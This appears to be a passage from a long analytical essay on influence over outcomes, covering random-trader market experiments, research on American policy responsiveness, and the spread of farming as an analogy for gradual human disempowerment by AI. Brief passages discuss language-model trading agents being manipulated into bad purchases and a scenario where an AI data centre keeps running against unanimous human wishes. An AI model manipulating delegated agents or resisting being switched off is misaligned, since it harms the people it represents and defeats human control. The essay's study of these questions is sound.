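Gode and Sunder also claimed that the random programs' prices converged to the level where supply and demand cross. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that this depends on the shapes of the two curves. When supply and demand are asymmetric, the average price among random traders can differ significantly from the theoretical price, and the size of the difference is predictable from the probabilities.

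This can happen, for example, if the four original buyers have plenty of money and face ten sellers, each with a cost of 3. The competitive price is 3, because six sellers will have no customer and any of them would undercut a higher price. But random sellers with the no-loss rule never accept less than 3 and often get more, so their average price must be above 3.

The right people still get the good in this market. All four buyers value it at more than 3, so each buys a unit if trading goes on long enough, and the total gain is 28 − 12 = 16, the largest possible. The price only affects how buyers and sellers divide the 16. At the competitive price the buyers would get all of it, but here the sellers get some.

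Cliff and Bruten concluded that traders need slightly more intelligence than Gode and Sunder's random programs had. Their own programs used elementary machine learning and came significantly closer to the human results. Gjerstad and Shachat doubt that the random programs' prices converged at all. In their comparison, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random programs, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that used past bids and trades to estimate which offers others would accept. The random programs' prices tend to approach the competitive level towards the end of a period, when the traders with the most room to bargain have left, but the next period starts with the same wide range.

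The result about total gains also has conditions. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated Gode and Sunder's findings but concluded that they depend crucially on a subtle, previously unnoticed feature of the market's rules. One rule that helps random traders cancels all outstanding offers after each trade, so everyone draws a new price. A buyer who values the good at 10 and happens to bid 2 will soon get another chance. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* found that without these fresh draws, the no-loss rule was no longer enough for an efficient result. Learning sharply increased efficiency in that setting but slightly reduced it when traders had fresh draws.

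Ladley reports that efficiency falls when random traders can take part in several linked markets. In experiments with resellable assets that pay dividends, human traders frequently push prices above the asset's fundamental value before a crash. So Gode and Sunder's result doesn't extend to whole economies. But their experiment shows that an outcome can depend on what people want without anyone making clever use of those wants, at least in a repeated auction for a single good.

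Nobody steered the price either. The random programs couldn't, because they didn't remember prices or react to them. The students each pursued their own profit, but none of them knew the market's supply and demand, so none could have aimed for $82 to $86. The experimenters knew the predicted price and had chosen the rules, but they didn't intervene when trades departed from that price. In markets with human traders, a price that is too high tends to fall because sellers without customers lower theirs. This is a little like the traffic department adjusting its toll, but the department has a target of its own, while the price towards which a market moves changes whenever buyers' wants or their money change.

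### When AI agents trade for people

The students in Sunder's course wrote trading programs to bid for them. A language model can take over more of the task, including working out from a written request what a person wants. *Magentic Marketplace (2025)* describes a simulated market for experiments on this kind of delegation. Language-model agents search for trading partners, make inquiries, sometimes negotiate, and complete transactions. The project uses invented data about consumers and businesses to measure the economic gains from such a market and to test how vulnerable its agents are to manipulation and bias.

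Invented consumers make influence easier to study because the experimenter can specify what each one wants, as Gode and Sunder specified their buyers' values, and then change it while leaving everything else alone. A high total gain in a single run would show that the consumers got what they wanted. Finding out whether they got it because they wanted it would require changing what they want, running the market again, and seeing whether their purchases changed accordingly.

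The random traders also suggest that delegation is most likely to go wrong when an agent misunderstands what the person it represents wants. Suppose an agent represents the buyer who values the good at 10. If the agent bids erratically but never above 10, a double auction can make up for much of its poor bidding. If it misreads her limit as 5, the buyers at 8 and 6 get the two units, at a price between 5 and 6. The total gain falls from 10 to 6, and the person who wanted the good most goes without it. Counting sales would not reveal the mistake, because the market still sells two units.

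Manipulation could instead lead her to make a bad purchase. If a seller's agent persuades her agent to pay 12, she ends up worse off. The no-loss rule would have prevented that sale.

A market in which agents search and negotiate also lacks some of the double auction's protection. Gjerstad and Shachat recount a 1948 experiment in which the economist Edward Chamberlin let buyers and sellers meet at random and haggle. Prices were volatile, and the traders captured only a fraction of the possible gains. When Vernon Smith replaced private haggling with a public double auction in 1962, prices quickly approached the competitive level. An agent that contacts a few businesses and accepts one offer is probably closer to Chamberlin's traders than to Smith's, so its skill should matter more than Gode and Sunder's result suggests.

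Trading between people and programs can work well when the programs have exact values or costs to work with. Gjerstad and Shachat describe five sessions in which programs that learned from past trades faced human traders on the other side of the market. In the steadiest period of all five sessions, the price spread was about a twentieth of what is typical for random programs. Because the programs were given their values or costs, the sessions don't test whether an agent can understand what a person wants.

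Even an agent that understood its principal perfectly could offer only the money she had. If each of the four buyers had 4 to spend and such an agent to spend it, three of them would still buy nothing.

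## Public policy in the United States: getting what you want and getting it because you want it

A citizen can get the policy she wants without doing anything to bring it about. In "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" (1980), the political philosopher Brian Barry defined success as getting the outcome you want, luck as getting it without trying, and decisiveness as the difference that trying makes. If all three are probabilities, success equals luck plus decisiveness.

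Suppose Anna wants the council to build a cycle path and Boris wants a playground. The cycle path has an 80 per cent chance of being built if Anna does nothing and 85 per cent if she campaigns. The playground has a 10 per cent chance if Boris does nothing and 50 per cent if he campaigns. Campaigning makes eight times as much difference for Boris, but Anna is still more likely to get what she wants, perhaps because the mayor cycles. A single voter in a national election is more like Anna. Her decisiveness, in Barry's sense, is the tiny chance that her vote decides the result, so if her candidate wins, her success is almost entirely luck.

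The philosopher Niko Kolodny draws a similar contrast between correspondence and influence. A decision corresponds to a person's wishes if it matches them, but she influences it only if her wishes or choices help to bring it about. A kind dictator could make decisions that match everybody's wishes without anybody else having any influence over them.

Barry's test varies whether people try to get what they want, which isn't quite the same as varying what they want. The town's largest employer might never campaign, because the council drops any plan it expects the employer to dislike. Campaigning would add nothing, so by Barry's measure the employer is merely lucky, but the council's plans would change if the employer wanted something different. The question is therefore whether public policy depends on what citizens want, even when they don't campaign for it.

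### 1,779 proposed policies

The best-known attempt to answer this for the United States is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens and his team had collected questions from national surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002 that asked people whether they favoured a specific policy change. They checked whether each change took place within four years. Of the 1,779 proposed changes in the analysis, 588 took place in that time.

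*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness* (Enns, 2026) describes how Gilens measured what different income groups wanted. For each question, he fitted a curve relating people's support to their income, then used the estimated support at the 50th income percentile to represent average citizens and at the 90th to represent the affluent. The data also cover the positions of 43 prominent interest groups, including trade unions, the National Rifle Association and the Chamber of Commerce.

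Gilens and Page estimated how well each group's preferences predicted policy, first separately and then with all three in one model. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, reprints the main results:

| Whose preferences | Coefficient on its own | Coefficient with all three in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

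A larger coefficient means a proposal's chance of success rises more steeply with the group's support. In the last column, each coefficient measures this while holding the other two groups' preferences constant. When the model includes only one group at a time, average citizens seem to matter almost as much as the affluent. Their coefficient falls so close to zero when all three groups are included that chance could easily explain it.

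Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. They thought these citizens get the policies they favour only because influential people happen to favour them too. If so, policy doesn't depend on average Americans' preferences, even when it matches them.

### Why agreement hides influence

A hypothetical example shows how the apparent effect of average citizens could disappear like this. A government considers 100 proposals, does whatever the affluent want and ignores the middle class.

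| Affluent | Middle class | Proposals | Proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | In favour | 45 | 45 |
| Against | Against | 45 | 0 |
| In favour | Against | 5 | 5 |
| Against | In favour | 5 | 0 |

The middle class gets what it wants on 90 of 100 proposals, since 45 of the 50 it favours pass and only 5 of the 50 it opposes do. The same 50 would pass even if it reversed its opinion on all 100, though anyone who looked at the middle class alone would think it very influential.

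If the government followed the middle class and ignored the affluent, the first two rows would look the same. So 90 of the 100 proposals provide no evidence about which group the government follows, and a researcher has to rely on the ten where the groups disagree. Gilens's data have a similar problem, because the correlation between support at the 50th and 90th percentiles is 0.94, where 1 would mean that one group's support predicts the other's perfectly.

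### How often the middle class loses

Several critics have counted how often each group got its way when the two disagreed. Bashir found 185 proposals in the dataset on which average and affluent citizens were on opposite sides. Average citizens got their way on about 87 of them (47 per cent) and the affluent on about 98. The affluent also did little better than average citizens when each group was opposed by both the other and interest groups, getting their way 32 per cent of the time compared with 30 per cent.

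Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that the two groups agreed more than 90 per cent of the time and that the rich won 53 per cent of the disagreements. According to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, the policies that resulted when the rich won didn't lean systematically conservative or liberal.

Gilens replied to this kind of criticism by looking at proposals that one group strongly favoured. He found that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle class to get their way on these proposals. But Enns (2015) points out in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this comparison used only 5.1 per cent of the data. If the middle class had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, only about 20 outcomes would have been different between 1981 and 2004.

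These counts are a good answer to the popular version of Gilens and Page's result, in which the rich almost always win. They don't show that the two groups have equal influence, because a group also wins when a proposal it opposes fails. Suppose the groups disagree on 100 proposals. The affluent want the change in 80 cases, and 40 per cent of those pass. The middle class wants it in the other 20, and 10 per cent of those pass. Each group then wins 50 times, but the affluent get 32 changes they want and the middle class gets only 2. The other 48 middle-class wins are proposals that failed.

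Bashir's own figures suggest something like this could be happening. When the groups disagree, average citizens are more likely than the affluent to prefer the status quo. American policy also changes slowly, whoever wants the change. When at least 80 per cent of average citizens favoured a change, it happened 47 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the affluent. Some of the middle class's victories may therefore be luck in Barry's sense.

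Enns used the similarity of the two groups' preferences to explain why the middle class doesn't vote out politicians who supposedly ignore it. On his account, as Gilens summarises it in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, policy usually matches what the middle class wants. This may well be true, but the match could last only as long as the affluent wanted the same things, so it doesn't refute Gilens and Page's claim about influence.

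### Can the statistics separate the two groups?

Bashir also questioned the coefficient of 0.03. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had considerable influence, with a true coefficient of about 0.4, and analysed them as Gilens and Page had analysed the real data. In more than 20 per cent of the trials, the estimate was still close to zero.

The simulation was flawed, though its result would be a serious problem if it were sound. When Gilens reran it, he found that Bashir had generated about 50,000 artificial datasets and kept only 2,500, in which each group's separate association with policy resembled the one in the real data. This selected datasets in which average citizens happened to appear unusually weak, with an average coefficient of only 0.11. Once Gilens kept all the datasets and stopped reducing the simulated outcomes to yes or no, fewer than 1 per cent of the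 estimates were close to zero. A high correlation between two groups makes estimates less precise, but it doesn't by itself push one of them towards zero. Bashir's count of who won the disagreements doesn't rely on the simulation, so it still stands.

Gilens and Page's correction for survey error is harder to defend. Both groups' preferences come from the same surveys, so an oddly worded question can distort both in the same direction. Without a correction, the model with both groups gave coefficients that Gilens and Page themselves found implausible. By comparing similar questions from the same year, they estimated that shared error accounted for 17 per cent of the covariance between the two groups' measured preferences. Removing this error lowered the correlation between those preferences from 0.94 to 0.78. But Enns shows that the results depend heavily on the size of the correction, and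 he thinks the correction is almost certainly too large.

Enns's 2026 study mainly concerns another method, which Gilens had used in earlier work and many researchers have copied. The method keeps only proposals on which two groups' support differs by more than ten percentage points. This seems like a sensible way to find out whom the government follows when people disagree. Comparing the poor, at the 10th income percentile, with the affluent leaves 723 proposals. On these, Gilens's coefficient was 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent.

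The following invented proposals show why those figures can mislead. Suppose each row describes the same number of proposals.

| Who likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Whichever group likes a proposal more, it is more likely to pass when more of the poor support it. But if we combine all four rows, the poor seem to have no effect. Proposals pass 40 per cent of the time whether 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the poor support them, while the chance rises from 30 to 50 per cent as support among the affluent rises from 30 to 70 per cent. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

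This table does not establish whether the poor have influence. A government that responded only to the affluent could produce it by passing 15 per cent of proposals with no affluent support, and half a percentage point more for each percentage point of affluent support. A government that gave both groups equal weight could also produce it, if the proposals that the affluent like more were easier to pass for some other reason. So could a government that responded only to the poor, if that other reason were strong enough.

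Enns showed both halves of the problem with simulations that copied the features of Gilens's data. When he gave the poor and the affluent equal influence, Gilens's method produced typical coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what Gilens had found. Enns removed this distortion by matching proposals so that both kinds of proposal had the same range of support, but he then found an apparent effect of 0.31 for the poor even in simulations where only the affluent had influence. He concluded that we can't tell from Gilens's data whether policy responds to any particular income group.

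Enns also distrusts the older method because of its results in other applications. Researchers who used it to compare men and women found that policy ignored women's preferences or even went against them, although women make up more than half the population and vote more often than men. Enns found that the method also implied policy had ignored Democrats and independents for over two decades.

One advantage of the affluent remains after his correction, at least as a pattern in the data. When Enns compared proposals with the same level of support among the poor, those that the affluent liked more had over three times the odds of passing. He is cautious about calling this influence, because some of these proposals were unpopular with everybody. In 1986, for example, 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme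 for older Americans. A better chance of passing that cut would hardly have been a victory for the affluent, most of whom didn't support it. Business groups or politicians may have wanted it instead.

Enns's positive result is about the public as a whole. The public's preferences are almost uncorrelated with those of interest groups, so he could estimate the two effects separately. The coefficient was 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for groups with a mass membership, such as unions. The difference between the public and business groups could be due to chance.

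Enns's study undermines the claim that policy is unrelated to what average Americans want, but it doesn't show that policy responds to them as much as to anyone else. The public's preferences correlate at 0.95 with those of both the poor and the affluent, so a government that followed only the affluent would seem to respond to the public too. The association between opinion and policy could also arise partly because politicians persuade people to support policies already planned.

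### People and policies outside the data

The affluent in this debate are not very rich. Enns estimates that a family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. Gilens and Page suspected that a much smaller and wealthier group had most of the influence they had detected. In an exchange about the 2026 study, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens"?* (2026), Enns agrees that political influence probably rises towards the top of the income distribution. But he argues that a study of the 90th percentile can't measure how much influence the super-rich have, since their preferences may be quite different.

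The data also include only proposals that somebody put into a survey. If a billionaire persuaded politicians never to raise a subject, the dataset might not contain it. The data can miss voters' influence for a similar reason. Politicians who expect to lose office if they abolish a popular pension may never propose doing so. Voters would then have something like standby control over pensions.

According to Bashir, the preferences in Gilens and Page's model explain only about 7 per cent of the variation in policy outcomes, and 23 per cent of changes went ahead even when neither average nor affluent citizens favoured them. The data record only whether a change took place, so they cannot show whether anyone steered it, as a lobbying organisation or a congressional committee might steer a tax break.

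### Would it happen if enough people wanted it?

The debate over gradual disempowerment has produced a more direct test of influence. The test is whether a particular outcome would happen if a majority of citizens wanted it, if a supermajority such as three quarters wanted it, and if everyone wanted it. The outcome could be, for example, a company switching off a data centre and no longer running a particular AI model.

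A majority would probably fail the test. In a liberal democracy, the company has legal protections, and the government has to follow procedures that can take years. Even a supermajority might not get its way reliably, and it certainly wouldn't quickly. So critics of the gradual disempowerment argument can say that most people never had the power that AI would supposedly take away. Companies already break laws, and a small number of people already have much of the power.

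One reply is that a supermajority could usually get the data centre switched off if it cared enough. If three quarters of voters strongly wanted this, most members of Congress would have good reason to pass a law. The president would probably agree, and if not, two thirds of each house could override a veto. A supermajority could fail because it contained few powerful people, but that would show that power is unevenly spread among humans, not that humans as a whole had lost it.

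Critics reply that most people may take little comfort in knowing that other humans hold the power they lack. They add that powerful people often want different things from everybody else, partly because they are powerful, so we can't assume that Congress or the president would join the supermajority. And if power is already concentrated, it might pass quite quickly from a few people to AI systems. Some who take the argument seriously see this as a continuation of older technologies that help turn money into influence. Others expect a sharper break once people's work is no longer needed.

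The two sides are partly talking about different changes in preferences. The critics imagine a change in what most citizens want while the preferences of the people in power stay the same, whereas the other side allows the preferences of the people in power to change too. The research on American policy concerns the first kind of change. Even if Gilens and Page were entirely right, their result would show only that most Americans had less influence than they thought. It couldn't show that humanity as a whole had lost influence, because policy would still depend on what some humans wanted.

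Unanimous wishes aren't always enough to change an outcome, as the commuters found when the ring road closed and they all had to join the queue on the bridge. If everyone wanted the data centre off, its owners and engineers would want that too and could switch it off. But the owners might keep it running if they feared that a competitor would take their customers as soon as they stopped. To test what people can do together, we therefore have to ask what would happen if they could also make a binding agreement. If the data centre kept running even then, despite the efforts of its owners, its engineers and the government, differences in power between humans could no longer explain it.

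## The spread of farming: everyone took part and nobody chose

Twelve thousand years ago, almost everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Farming then spread until nearly everyone lived by it. Foragers could not have made a binding agreement to stop this, because they lived on several continents, could not contact most of the others, and could not have known what a few planted fields would lead to.

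Garfinkel and Assadi both use this history to question whether humanity has ever controlled its course. Millions of people cleared fields, stored grain, had children and fought their neighbours for land, so people contributed to the outcome. But nobody decided that farming should displace foraging. Garfinkel adds that nobody chose what came with it either, including complex states, widespread slavery, new diseases and stricter divisions between the sexes. The writer Jared Diamond called farming humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

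It is hard to see how anyone could have steered the shift to farming. According to *Spread of the cycles*, farming began independently at least six to ten times. Even within one region, it may have had no obvious starting point. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering to Plant Domestication* describes a series of small steps that each gave people slightly more control over the plants they ate. Someone who weeded a patch of wild barley was steering what grew there, but not what people would eat in the distant future.

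Assadi also thinks most people would probably have rejected the change if they could have chosen. This is harder to establish because we have no record of what Stone Age foragers wanted. Researchers can study only whether the first farmers were worse off, which is indirect evidence of what people would have chosen had they known the result.

### Were the first farmers worse off?

*Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging* (Bowles 2011) estimated how much food people got for an hour's work. Bowles used archaeological data and records of recent foragers and of farmers with only hand tools. He included the time spent husking and grinding, and the labour spent growing grain that was kept for seed or spoiled.

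| What the estimate allows for | Farming (kcal per hour) | Foraging (kcal per hour) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and labour only | 1,041 | 1,662 | 0.63 |
| A forager's level of risk, and impatience for the harvest | 954 | 1,628 | 0.59 |
| A farmer's greater risk, and the effect of delay on reproduction | 951 | 1,628 | 0.58 |

At the rates in the first row, a forager works about 72 minutes to get 2,000 kilocalories, and a farmer about 115. The second row concerns a foraging family thinking of planting a little, and the third compares whole groups. Farmers face more risk because one bad season can ruin most of what they eat. Bowles estimated that this risk was equivalent to losing 8 per cent of their food, compared with 2 per cent for foragers, who eat many wild species.

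The foraging figures vary widely, and one of Bowles's two statistical tests narrowly misses significance at the 5 per cent level. Recent people are also an imperfect guide to the Stone Age. But most of the likely errors make early farming look better than it was. Modern crops yield far more than the first ones, metal tools help farmers more than foragers, and recent foragers often live on poor land because farmers took the rest. One error makes early farming look worse, because the first farmers probably had more land each, so Bowles raised the farming figures by about 8 per cent to correct for it.

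Bowles argues that people took up farming despite its low returns because a forager would compare it with her least productive hour of foraging, not with her average hour. Suppose a family gets 2,500 kilocalories from an hour of collecting shellfish and 800 from an hour of collecting small seeds. If a garden yields 1,000 an hour, the family gains 200 by gardening instead of collecting seeds, but loses 1,500 if it then gives up the shellfish for a second hour of gardening.

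This explains why a family would keep a garden, but not why whole populations gave up most wild food. Bowles explains that shift by population growth and war. Farmers moved around less, which made children easier to raise, so their numbers could grow even if their health declined. Their grain and livestock were also worth stealing, which may have led them to acquire weapons they could then use to take their neighbours' land.

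Skeletons also provide evidence, because children who are hungry or often ill tend to become shorter adults. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that most studies have found that height fell when people took up farming, though some found no fall or a small rise. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming in Central/Southeast Europe*, examined 407 skeletons and found impaired growth followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

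Height also depends on genes, and migration changed Europe's population as well as its diet. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that European hunter-gatherers were genetically tall, and that genetic height fell sharply with the transition to farming. Early farmers may therefore have been short partly because of their ancestry.

To separate the two explanations, *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with predictions from their DNA. Relative to those predictions, people from the Neolithic, when farming arrived, were 3.82 centimetres shorter than people from earlier periods. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. When the researchers also accounted for broader differences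 in ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 centimetres and that probability rose to 12 per cent.

That evidence is suggestive but fairly weak, because the sample included only 46 Neolithic people and 23 from earlier periods, and the genetic scores explained about 8 per cent of the variation in height. Being short also doesn't necessarily mean life had become worse in every respect. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found smaller bodies among early farmers in the central Mediterranean, along with higher fertility and a growing population. One explanation it considers is that people's bodies put less energy into growth and more into reproduction. A woman who wanted a large family might have accepted that trade-off.

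Early farmers probably worked harder for their food than foragers did, and in many places they grew up less healthy. So it's plausible that most foragers would have voted against everyone taking up farming. But this doesn't show that a particular family was wrong to plant a garden or did so against its will.

### How 1 per cent becomes 99 per cent

Farming could have spread without converting a single forager. Suppose farmers are 1 per cent of a population and increase by 0.3 per cent a year, while foragers increase by 0.1 per cent. All children live as their parents did. The ratio of farmers to foragers starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.003/1.001 each year. For farmers to reach 99 per cent, the ratio has to become 99 to 1, which is 9,801 times as large. The number of years this takes is

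*T* = ln(9,801) / ln(1.003/1.001) ≈ 4,600.

| Years | Farmers' share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 7% |
| 2,000 | 35% |
| 2,300 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 80% |
| 4,000 | 97% |
| 4,600 | 99% |

Anyone living through the change would hardly notice it. In the first 30 years, the farmers' share rises from 1 per cent to about 1.06 per cent.

Nobody in this example attacks the foragers or takes their land. Their numbers grow about a hundredfold and they go on living as they like, but the farmers' numbers grow almost a millionfold. Real populations would soon run out of land, but each group's share of the population depends on the gap between the two growth rates, not on how high the rates are. If land is scarce, and farmers increase by 0.1 per cent a year while foragers decline by 0.1 per cent, the foragers are dying out, but the transition still takes about 4,600 years.

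The formula doesn't include how strongly the foragers prefer foraging, so the table would be the same if they liked it twice as much.

### Whose refusal would have mattered?

Even so, if everyone had refused to farm, the whole process would not have happened. The outcome therefore did depend on what people wanted, at least if we imagine changing everyone's wants at once. The growth example shows that this dependence was weak and that some people's wants mattered much more than others'.

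| Change in what people want | What happens to farming |
|---|---|
| Foragers like foraging twice as much | Farmers reach 99% after 4,600 years |
| Only 10 people in a million are willing to start farming | Farmers reach 99% after 8,100 years |
| Each year, 1 farmer in 1,000 goes back to foraging | Farmers level off at 50% |
| Each year, 1 farmer in 500 goes back to foraging | Farmers' share shrinks |
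| Everyone refuses to farm | Farming never starts |

Even if almost everyone refuses to farm, farming is only delayed, because the few who farm eventually outnumber everyone else. But it never takes over if as few as one in 500 farmers a year, or about 6 per cent over 30 years, are dissatisfied enough to return to foraging and raise their children as foragers.

However, they have to be able to return to foraging. Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. While only 80 people live there, they can try farming and give it up again. Once there are 1,000, at most 100 can go back to wild food, even if all of them hate farming. Similarly, after the ring road closed, all the commuters took the bridge whatever they thought of it. In the valley, though, nobody had to close anything, because most people lost the alternative when the farmers' children increased the population.

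*Spread of the cycles* gives a similar explanation of when people could change their minds. Foraging is productive at low population densities, but each additional forager finds less as the land fills up, while early farmers with land to spare could expect roughly constant returns. Past a certain density, some farming becomes worthwhile, and people who take it up can still give it up. The spread of farming may therefore have depended considerably on farmers' preferences at first and much less once their populations had grown.

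### Competition and the open door

Allan Dafoe, who works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, thinks the same mechanism explains much of the history of technology. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that military and economic competition forces people to take up the options that new technologies create. Many groups may ignore a new technology, but once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to that group. Dafoe was replying to opponents of technological determinism, the view that technology dictates how societies develop, who have said that a technology only makes new options available.

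In Dafoe's account, some groups give in to pressure and those that don't are replaced. The growth example involves neither a threat nor a conquest, so even this kind of competition isn't strictly necessary. A difference in birth rates is enough to change how most people live, though not to drive the remaining foragers off their land.

In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi mentions that some people think ancient DNA supports the view that farmers displaced foragers. Population turnover in prehistoric Europe suggests that farming spread there partly because farmers moved, and not only because foragers copied them. But DNA alone can't establish that farmers took the land by force, because larger families or deaths from disease could leave a similar genetic pattern.

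Dafoe also argues that how much choice people seem to have depends on the scale we look at. Within one village, we may see people argue about whether to plant, who should own the field and what to do with the harvest. Over several thousand years and a whole continent, we may see only that villages with more food and more fighters became common.

### Communities that mixed farming with foraging, or gave it up

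In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow emphasise the smaller scale of individual communities, which they argue often chose farming deliberately, combined it with foraging or abandoned it. They think an account based only on competition leaves out much of what people decided for themselves.

There is good evidence that many communities did not rush into farming. *Spread of the cycles* notes that some populations went back from farming to foraging. Bowles reports that many others grew a little food for long periods without coming to rely on it. He also cites evidence that the domestication of rice in China took as long as 5,000 years, although people can fully domesticate a wild cereal in fewer than ten generations. *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* describes a slow process in the Near East too, with different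 regions taking different paths. This slow pace is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone had to farm to survive as soon as some people started. It doesn't prove that people were choosing carefully, since they may not have known how to breed better crops.

Some of this was probably steering. A village might have planted barley to get through the winter, seen two harvests fail and returned to gathering acorns. But no village was trying to make a particular share of the world's population farmers, and none could have observed that share or done much to change it.

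Local steering of this kind is compatible with Assadi's account. In the version of the growth example where one farmer in 1,000 returns to foraging each year for their own reasons, half the population still ends up farming. But Graeber and Wengrow's evidence counts against the stronger claim that competition made people's wishes irrelevant from the start. Competition could have had that effect only where neighbours could take the land or the population was too large to live on wild food, and many early communities faced neither condition.

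### Three ways out of an evolutionary future

Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which could in principle be enough for humanity to choose its future instead of leaving it to competition. A world government could ban practices that give people an advantage but that almost nobody wants. Independent groups could do the same through strong agreements with one another. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that groups could safely ignore their competitors.

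The first farmers' world had no government or agreement on that scale, but a few places had the third condition. Foragers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean were safe from farmers as long as nobody could sail there, and some islanders still live by foraging. Assadi's example of an agreement is a much smaller one from the 1970s, when the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by limiting licences, drawing lots for fishing spots and moving along by one spot each day. They monitored one another, so they didn't need the state to enforce the rules. The ozone treaty is an example of such coordination between states.

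If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, it is at least as likely as their all being absent. Suppose someone sees a 70 per cent chance of no world government. Without one, she sees a 60 per cent chance of no strong agreements, and without either, a 50 per cent chance of no strong defensive advantage. Leaving aside the chance that humanity dies out first, she should give an evolutionary future a probability of at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 per cent.

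Assadi doesn't defend any particular figures, but argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. Even if one does, humanity might not choose its future. A world government might eventually fall apart, or its leaders might not understand the long-term effects of their decisions.

Assadi accepts that modern societies often do things that put them at a disadvantage, but he thinks their freedom to do so could be temporary. He mentions that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and would probably help their economies. Constitutions and religions can also preserve their founders' decisions for centuries. People far above subsistence can tolerate some inefficiency, and when technology changes quickly, competition has little time to eliminate unsuitable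 practices. Both protections may disappear if growth and invention eventually stop.

### Can humanity lose control it never had?

Generalizing from this history, Garfinkel argues that no generation really gets to choose the future while strong competition or random drift continues. He therefore finds it unclear what people mean when they worry that AI could make humanity lose control of its future.

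The physicist Tom Murphy makes a similar argument without focusing on AI. In *The Ride of Our Lives* (2022), he compares humanity to children on a fairground ride with an ornamental steering wheel. He argues that anything that gives a short-term competitive advantage, such as fire, farming, science or fossil fuels, comes to dominate, and those who decline it lose out to those who adopt it. Murphy still hopes that people can learn to steer once they understand the forces that have carried them along.

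The economist Robin Hanson expects machines to outcompete humans for jobs, but doubts that this would greatly increase value drift, the tendency of values to change over generations. Human culture can already produce a very wide range of values, so he sees no reason for people who worry about drift to focus on AI. Garfinkel disagrees, because human biology at least strongly favours some values over others, and AI systems needn't have the same biases.

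Nobody controlled the spread of farming, which supports the objection's premise that nobody has steered humanity's long-run course. But people still had influence to lose. A band of foragers that picked its own camps and moved on when game became scarce was steering its own life. If farmers then cleared the valley, the band lost that ability, and what its members wanted made less difference to how people there lived.

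Garfinkel himself doesn't dismiss the worries about AI. He offers three more precise versions of what could happen if people handle it badly:

1. Even the most powerful humans might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them.
2. People might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
3. Humanity might miss a rare opportunity to take control of its future by coordinating and making some decisions permanent.

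He illustrates the first with *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people in a simulated world. They may have almost as much control over the long-run future as hunter-gatherers did 20,000 years ago, but far less control over their own lives. The second version, which concerns correspondence, could come true without any loss of influence, for instance if people freely chose something and later regretted it. The third concerns steering that nobody has yet achieved.

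None of the three requires AI systems to disobey their users. Garfinkel compares the missed opportunity to the Baruch Plan, a proposal to put nuclear weapons under international control, which failed mainly because of politics, not the design of the weapons.

In the discussion that followed, one participant suggested that AI could still be a special danger because it allows futures that people today would like much less. Garfinkel agreed, but pointed out that farming had done the same from the foragers' point of view. He thinks the AI transition could turn out much worse by our values than the farming transition did by the foragers' values. But how bad an outcome is and how much freedom people have to choose it are separate questions.

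### Losing the chance to steer

According to another reply in the same discussion, even though humanity has never controlled its future, it could lose the potential to do so. For example, the city without a toll could be free to install one next year, but its council could instead lease the bridge to a company for 999 years under a contract that forbids tolls. The traffic wouldn't change, but the city, which never controlled it, could no longer gain control. This is a smaller loss than losing standby control, because the city had no toll to switch on.

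A stronger version is that AI will bring the future under the control of someone or something for the first time, whatever people do. The transition would then be humanity's first and last chance to decide who or what controls it. The participant who proposed this recognised that it is less likely to be true than the claim that AI is one opportunity among several, but he thought it might still be important enough to justify most work on AI risk.

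Both versions require the potential to be real. The foragers of 12,000 years ago had almost none, because they couldn't have monitored one another's fields even if they had all agreed not to plant any. Governments today can at least communicate and inspect, so steering may have become possible only recently. If it has, we can learn little about what people could now lose from the fact that nobody steered the spread of farming.

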